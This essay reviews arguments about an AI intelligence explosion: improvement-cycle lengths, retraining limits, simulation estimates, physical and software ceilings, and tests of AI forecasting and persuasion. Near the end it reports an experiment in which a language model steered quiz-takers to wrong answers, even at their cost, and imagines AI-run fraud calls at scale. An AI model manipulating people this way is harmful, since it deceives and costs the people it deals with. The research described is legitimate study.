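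Ord warns against confusing generation time, the length of each improvement cycle, with doubling time, the usual measure of AI progress. Suppose a company's cycles each take a year, and successive cycles multiply its AI's capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. The company still improves its AI only once a year, even though a graph of these doubling times would seem to be heading for a singularity.

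His other example is an AI whose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Many people who know the standard growth equation would take this to be singular, because in that equation all growth that is faster than exponential is singular. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability is about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 81 million times after two. It accelerates forever without becoming infinite. (Ord gives the formula as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with t in months, which treats the percentages as continuously compounded and so rises faster still.)

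A finite run of data therefore cannot confirm or rule out singular growth unless someone already knows the right equation. Growth could be slow over one range of capability and much faster over the next, or the reverse. An 81-million-fold increase in two years would be a reason to worry even if nobody knew whether growth would become infinite.

### Seconds, months and decades

AI companies have several improvement loops of very different lengths. In the shortest, an agent can rewrite part of its harness, the software around the model, in seconds and start using the new version at once. Improving the pretraining of the next model takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades.

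Shorter loops allow faster progress, but Ord expects very short ones to run out of improvements soon, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its harness without changing the model inside it would probably soon run out of improvements. This fits the early plateau that researchers found in self-editing programs. The loops with the most room for improvement tend to be longer, so an explosion would depend on how far AI could shorten them.

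*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research plan for recursive self-improvement, notes that larger gains in one generation of AI don't necessarily reduce the time the next one needs. It also mentions the rising cost of validation. A more capable model may need longer tests before a company can trust it to build its successor, and those tests are part of the generation time.

### How short a training run can get

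AI researchers can't get the full benefit of better training methods, no matter how quickly they find them, until a new model has finished training, which now takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that this delay would slow an explosion but not prevent it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, the company can train an equally good model in half the time.

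Retraining has the greatest effect on the most extreme scenarios, where the pace of progress doubles after the fewest doublings of software efficiency. Suppose that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires one more doubling. The pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, it now takes two, and acceleration takes twice as long.

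This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which training is still slow when AI takes over the research. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
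|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long if the first training run lasts 30 days, and more than three times as long if it lasts 100. The infinities aren't realistic, but the comparison is useful.

Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Companies have lengthened runs to get more computation from the same chips. They could shorten them by using more chips at once or accepting a smaller gain from each run. Epoch AI also calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on the current trend runs would reach that limit around 2027. If AI sped up research, long runs would make even less sense, because the methods used at the start would be out of date by the end.

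Training time can't keep shrinking forever. Cutting it from 90 days to one day takes between six and seven halvings, and cutting it to one minute takes 17. If all 17 had to come from more efficient software, the company would use up a 130,000-fold efficiency gain that could have made the model more capable instead. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because training changes the weights in a long series of updates, and each update has to wait for the one before. Forethought assumes that companies can spread the work over enough chips, and says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't.

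A company can also improve its AI without training a new model from scratch, by giving the existing model better tools, running it more efficiently or training it further on particular skills. Forethought thinks that large enough gains of this kind could allow a very fast explosion even if full training runs stayed long. Ord's doubts about short loops apply here too, though less to further training, because it changes the model itself. An important unknown is therefore how far a company can improve an old model before it needs a new one. Companies could measure this, and Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times for both pretraining and later reinforcement learning.

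### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects progress to go through four phases if generation times can fall a long way but not to zero. It begins as exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the cycles are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

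For example, suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first cycle takes six months, and each later cycle takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum cycle length, capability would become infinite after 60 months. Now suppose no cycle can take less than one month. The first 17 cycles are unchanged, taking 50 months and making the AI about 130,000 times as capable. Capability then doubles every month, so after 60 months it is about 134 million times its starting level instead of infinite.

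Ord assumes here that each cycle improves capability by the same percentage. If that percentage grew from cycle to cycle, progress would keep accelerating after the generation time stopped falling, and if it shrank, progress would slow down before reaching any ceiling.

The machine-speed phase could still be fast and dangerous despite these limits. With a minimum generation time of one week and a gain of 10% per cycle, AI would become about 140 times as capable every year. Ord adds that moving along the old curve ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress each year. According to Wiblin's (2026) notes to an interview recorded in July, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The theorem alone doesn't support that view, because it rules out only infinite growth, and finite growth could be large enough to count as an explosion.

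### A simulation of a software explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025) make the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They start from the moment when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally good AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They then hold the stock of chips fixed and run the growth equation many times with randomly chosen inputs.

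| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Software had recently been doubling every three months in their units, which count gains in capability as well as efficiency. An immediate eightfold speed-up therefore makes the first doubling take about 11 days. After each doubling, the time for the next one changes by a factor of

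2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

If r is above 1, the factor is less than 1 and progress speeds up. Davidson and Houlden also lower r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software can't improve any more. If r starts at the middle value of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress then begins to slow.

They report the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting the gains from both chips and software.

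| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

About three years of progress separated GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, from the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in a single year would require a fundamentally new approach to AI.

They don't formally rank the inputs, but rough arithmetic suggests that the immediate speed-up matters most. They assume that software has recently produced half of AI progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Their middle value for the immediate speed-up is eight. If the pace then stayed constant, and ignoring the limits of software, their range for this input alone would give about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one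 year and a 17% chance of ten. The full simulation gives almost the same figures, seemingly because acceleration in some runs roughly offsets slowing in others.

The one-year results depend largely on the size of the immediate speed-up, but the four-month results depend much more on r and the distance to the limits, because they require more acceleration after it. To fit three years of progress into four months, software has to improve 18 times as fast as before, and to fit in ten years, 60 times as fast. The immediate speed-up alone would give about a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten.

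The evidence for the first jump is thin. Most of Davidson and Houlden's methods gave a speed-up of 10 to 28 times, but one was a survey of only five researchers and others relied on similar judgements. They chose a lower middle value because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements. They call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty, and their equation sets no fixed ceiling on how far extra labour can make up for scarce compute. If fixed compute capped the speed-up at six times, as some estimates from manufacturing imply, three years of progress in one year would become very unlikely.

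In one variation, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, which is closer to what has happened at AI companies since 2025. The chance of ten years of progress in a single year rises to 32%, probably because this variation also uses more favourable values for r and starts further from the limits. A second variation includes retraining and changes the results by no more than two percentage points.

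However, the retraining variation lets training time halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no minimum. The fastest scenarios depend heavily on this assumption. Four months is only slightly longer than one training run today, so three years of progress in that time would require much shorter runs or very large improvements to existing models. Unless companies can achieve one or the other, 41% is too high. The 57% chance for a full year depends less on this assumption, because even training runs as long as today's would leave time for three or four new models.

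## Whether capability has a ceiling

The fourth premise of the explosion argument is that AI capability can rise far above the human level. Few people who study the subject literally mean that AI could improve "without a ceiling", though enthusiasts sometimes describe it that way. Ord is not sure that anyone who models intelligence explosions expects capability to become infinite, even though some of their equations predict it. Serious proponents claim only that the limit is far above the human level, which is all the premise requires. If an AI became a million times as productive as all human laboratories and then stopped improving, it would have a ceiling, but people would still struggle to compete with it.

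An intelligence explosion could end far below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions that began with different AI systems need not end at the same level. Ord warns that people sometimes assume an explosion would end only at those limits, and then picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

### Why the human level is not a natural stopping point

The human brain evolved under constraints that have nothing to do with how much intelligence is possible. It runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy a resting body uses, and for most of history people had to find the food to supply it. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, more than a million times slower than signals in an optical fibre.

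Davidson and Houlden point out that the brain also learns under constraints. A connection between two neurons changes according to what happens nearby, whereas a training algorithm can adjust every weight in a neural network in light of the final result. People also don't live long enough to make full use of their brains. By a very rough count, a brain has 10<sup>14</sup> connections and takes in one piece of data per second, or about a billion in 30 years. A rule of thumb for language models is to train on 20 pieces of data per weight. At that ratio, a brain would need about 60 million years of data. The brain may well follow a different rule, but it would be surprising if a human lifetime were the ideal length.

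Genewein and colleagues list advantages that digital minds have over human ones and that grow as computers improve. An AI can read several books in seconds, think faster on faster chips, and hold far more in working memory than a person can. It can move to a better computer. Its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause the copies or restore them from a backup. Copies of the same model can also share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

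Such easy communication may have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form deep, general ideas because they can exchange so little information. Someone who can say only a few words a second has to work out what is essential. Machines that can send each other everything might never need to. Models trained on human writing do seem to learn human abstractions, though nobody knows whether they learn enough of them.

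Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one considers whole organisations of AI systems. That qualification matters because speed, copying and shared memory increase the amount of thinking but don't guarantee that any single system will have ideas beyond human reach. The evidence that single systems can outperform people comes from particular fields where they already have, such as chess, Go and parts of mathematics.

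### Energy and chips

Ord's list of possible ceilings includes the resources available and the type of hardware. Physics allows a rough estimate of both. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is Landauer's limit. At room temperature it comes to about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures.

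In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) convert this into a limit for AI chips. A typical operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, which erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. They round the total to ten erased bits per operation, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Chips performed about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule in early 2025, so there was room for a three-million-fold improvement.

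The brain is also far below the limit. If it does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 20 watts, a common but very uncertain estimate, it performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule. That makes it five times as efficient as the chips, but the limit is still 600,000 times higher than the brain's figure.

Today's kind of chip would reach a ceiling much sooner. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the current approach has room for about a 200-fold improvement. The remaining factor of 15,000 would require a new technology. But Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information, so reversible computers, which don't, could in principle exceed it.

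More chips also need more energy. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Collecting all the Sun's light would multiply the supply by another billion.

| Source of improvement | Room for growth |
|---|---|
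| Better software | about 10<sup>13</sup> times, possibly more |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 10<sup>6</sup> times |
| More chips, powered from Earth | about 10<sup>5</sup> times |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's light | about 10<sup>9</sup> times more |

These, multiplied together, allow effective compute to grow 10<sup>33</sup>-fold. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

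Beyond the solar system, growth would be slow. Ord notes that our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but an expanding civilisation can reach new ones only as fast as it can travel. The volume it occupies grows at most with the cube of time, far slower than exponential growth. A mind spread across the galaxy would also think slowly as a whole, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross that distance.

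### How much better software could get

The software figure matters most for the near future, because a company could pursue those gains without new factories, but it is also the least certain. Davidson and Houlden reach a similar range, 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>, by comparing AI training with human learning.

They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 years of learning. If the first AI that can replace human AI researchers takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. They allow for a gap of anywhere from 100 to a million times. They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible.

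| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | at least 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication within teams | 3 to 10 times |

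The low estimates multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to almost 10<sup>14</sup>. Davidson and Houlden reduce the top figure to 10<sup>10</sup> because some of the gains may overlap.

Nobody has measured most of these factors. In an online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Davidson said he had asked various people how AI might improve on the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be. He called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation assumed. The training efficiency of GPT-2 rose about 100-fold in three years. Davidson and Houlden know of no much larger gain over any period, yet even their low estimate is a millionfold improvement.

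The estimates make it unlikely that software is already close to its limit. A person learns to do research with far less computation than a leading AI model uses in training, so at least one more efficient method exists. But neural networks as companies now build them may not be able to use it. Ord lists this as a separate ceiling, since the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible program for the same computer. Genewein and colleagues see no theoretical barrier to reaching superintelligence with the current approach, but they add that the theory is inconclusive and that today's models are still weak at learning continually, planning robustly and handling very long tasks.

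### Missing data and early stalls

Of these ceilings, training data seems most likely to keep some abilities near the human level. Most of the text AI learns from contains only what people knew and managed to write down. Ord points out that this text lacks a lot of information that depends on context or that people can't put into words. A surgeon may know how healthy tissue feels without being able to describe it, and the real reason a company's last reorganisation failed may not be in any document.

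A robot could learn how tissue feels, but only by touching a lot of it. For work that nobody can score automatically, even unlimited compute might not help much, so Ord thinks AI could remain below human level in some fields even after a complete explosion in efficiency.

Progress may also stop early because of a weakness in the AI that starts the loop. Suppose the first automated researchers are very good at refining neural networks but bad at noticing when a different approach would be better. They could use up every refinement and then get stuck, even if much greater capability were possible. A system might also become too large and complicated for its designers to improve. The standard growth equation can't represent a stall like this, because its diminishing returns slow progress without ever stopping it.

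Even if AI abilities stopped improving, the amount of AI work would keep growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even with AI no more capable than today's, anyone could then run projects that only the richest companies can afford now.

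### Problems that stay hard

Some limits apply to any intelligence. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn facts it couldn't work out, and many experiments can't be hurried. If doctors want to know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years, and no simulation can predict this accurately enough, they have to wait five years.

Other problems require too much computation. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through a set of cities. One well-known method always finds the best route, but each additional city roughly doubles the work. A computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only about ten more cities, since ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Intelligence helps more than extra power here, because a cleverer program can often find a nearly perfect route quickly. Genewein and colleagues stress that many of these limits describe the worst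 case, and that approximate answers are often good enough.

Many of the limits are also unproven. Computer scientists have long suspected that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the puzzle's size, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. If these refutations are right, one of the field's best-known limits is weaker than experts thought.

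Even a real barrier may not protect much. Trying every 128-bit encryption key, at a trillion keys a second, would take about ten billion billion years. But an AI could read an encrypted message by stealing the key or tricking its owner into revealing it.

Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If instruments became a thousand times as accurate, the initial error would take about ten doublings to grow back to its old size. That adds about twenty days of useful forecast, and a millionfold improvement adds only about forty. An AI might build a better model of the atmosphere, but once the model was right, more intelligence would not extend the forecast without better measurements.

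Genewein and colleagues caution that such general limits rarely show whether a particular achievement is possible. For example, logic and physics don't establish whether AI can cure ageing.

### Tasks with little room above skilled people

For some tasks, the ceiling may be only slightly higher than the best human performance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that this is true of several abilities that people hope for or fear in AI. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess in relatively few real-world tasks. Machines win at chess largely through speed, which they consider irrelevant to most work. Because people can also use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people assisted by AI.

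In many fields, they argue, some error is unavoidable because the events themselves are partly random, and skilled people are already close to that minimum. The idea is easy to make exact for forecasts. One common way to score a forecast is to take the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average penalty is

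p(1 − p) + (q − p)<sup>2</sup>

Only the second part depends on skill. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster's average penalty is 0.21. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22, only 0.01 more.

However, p is fixed only for a given amount of information. An election that looks like a coin toss to a newspaper reader may be much less uncertain to someone who has interviewed 100,000 voters. An AI that found more evidence, or noticed connections in old evidence that people had missed, could reduce error that had seemed unavoidable. Nobody knows how much of the uncertainty in world events comes from true randomness.

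Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at two tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, predicted that both claims would prove false.

Their broader claim is already weaker in mathematics, where AI has solved long-open problems, often with little human help. These results matter for premise 4 because an explosion requires room for improvement in AI research, not a high ceiling in every task, and nothing suggests that human researchers are close to the best possible in that field. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are more relevant to how much power a superintelligence would have over people.

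### Forecasting against professionals

The prediction about forecasting is the easier of the two to test. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's average score against the professionals, where a negative number means the professionals did better.

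| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score compares the probabilities the teams assigned to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question a 60% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

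A gap that small could easily be luck. On the 99 questions that both teams answered in the spring tournament, Metaculus calculated a 95% interval for the gap of −4.87 to 2.37. Where the professionals gave 60%, the bots' usual equivalent could therefore be anything from 57% to 61%. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie, because there is too little data to show that the teams are equally good, though there is enough to show that neither was far ahead.

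Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots, though it is shrinking. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

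Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far. If professionals are already near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stay level. But the 2026 scores would look the same if AI were passing the professionals on its way up. Bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, so a temporary tie is quite plausible. A few more seasons should help show whether AI stays level or pulls ahead.

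The spring results hint that there is still room to improve. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the teams must sometimes have given very different probabilities. Any given body of evidence has only one best forecast, so when the teams disagreed, at least one of them was making avoidable mistakes, unless one had better information.

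Nobody can directly measure how far away the limit is. Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a forecaster's hit rate means little by itself, because anyone can correctly predict every sunrise. Forecasters can only be compared with one another.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher on questions from prediction markets. The superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. The institute says the human score is a reference point that AI may exceed.

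*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a post on a forecasting forum, compares 527 entrants with the current market price supplied with each market question, which is already a forecast. Of these entrants, 442 did worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants tested. This fits the idea that good forecasts are already close to the limit. But with so many entrants, one would need a very large lead to rule out luck, so the analysis could miss a small real advantage.

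AI may have more room to outperform people in business forecasting. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) found that a system from the start-up Samaya beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 80,000 tries. But analysts' estimates are easy to beat. Large American companies report earnings above them about three-quarters of the time, so a program that always guessed slightly higher than the analysts would also beat them most of the time.

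AI forecasters that were only as accurate as humans would still have large practical advantages. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while a government with AI forecasters could ask 10,000 questions in a morning. He adds that researchers still need to find out how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions matter more for decisions, because a government choosing between two policies needs to know what each would lead to.

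### Persuasion and self-interest

The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret, because most experiments require very little of the people being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a well-known example, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, they could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. Neither kind of test shows whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

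In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an experiment that came closer. People took a quiz for money while either a paid human or a language model tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The model succeeded more often than the humans, even when its advice cost people money. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the stakes were small and people who don't know the answer to a quiz question can't tell that following bad advice is against their interests.

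The prediction also depends on whether deception counts. Victims of fraud act against their own interests every day, nearly always because someone has convinced them that they will benefit. If deception counts, human fraudsters have already shown that the task is possible, and the question is how much better an AI could do it. If only people who know they are harming themselves count, the prediction may well be true, but it leaves out most of the danger.

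Narayanan and Kapoor also leave open whether to allow for people's limited patience, which they call a minor limitation, but it may not be minor. A human fraudster who phones 50 people a day and fools one in 10,000 finds a victim about every 200 days. An AI that is no more convincing but makes 50 million calls a day finds 5,000 victims a day.
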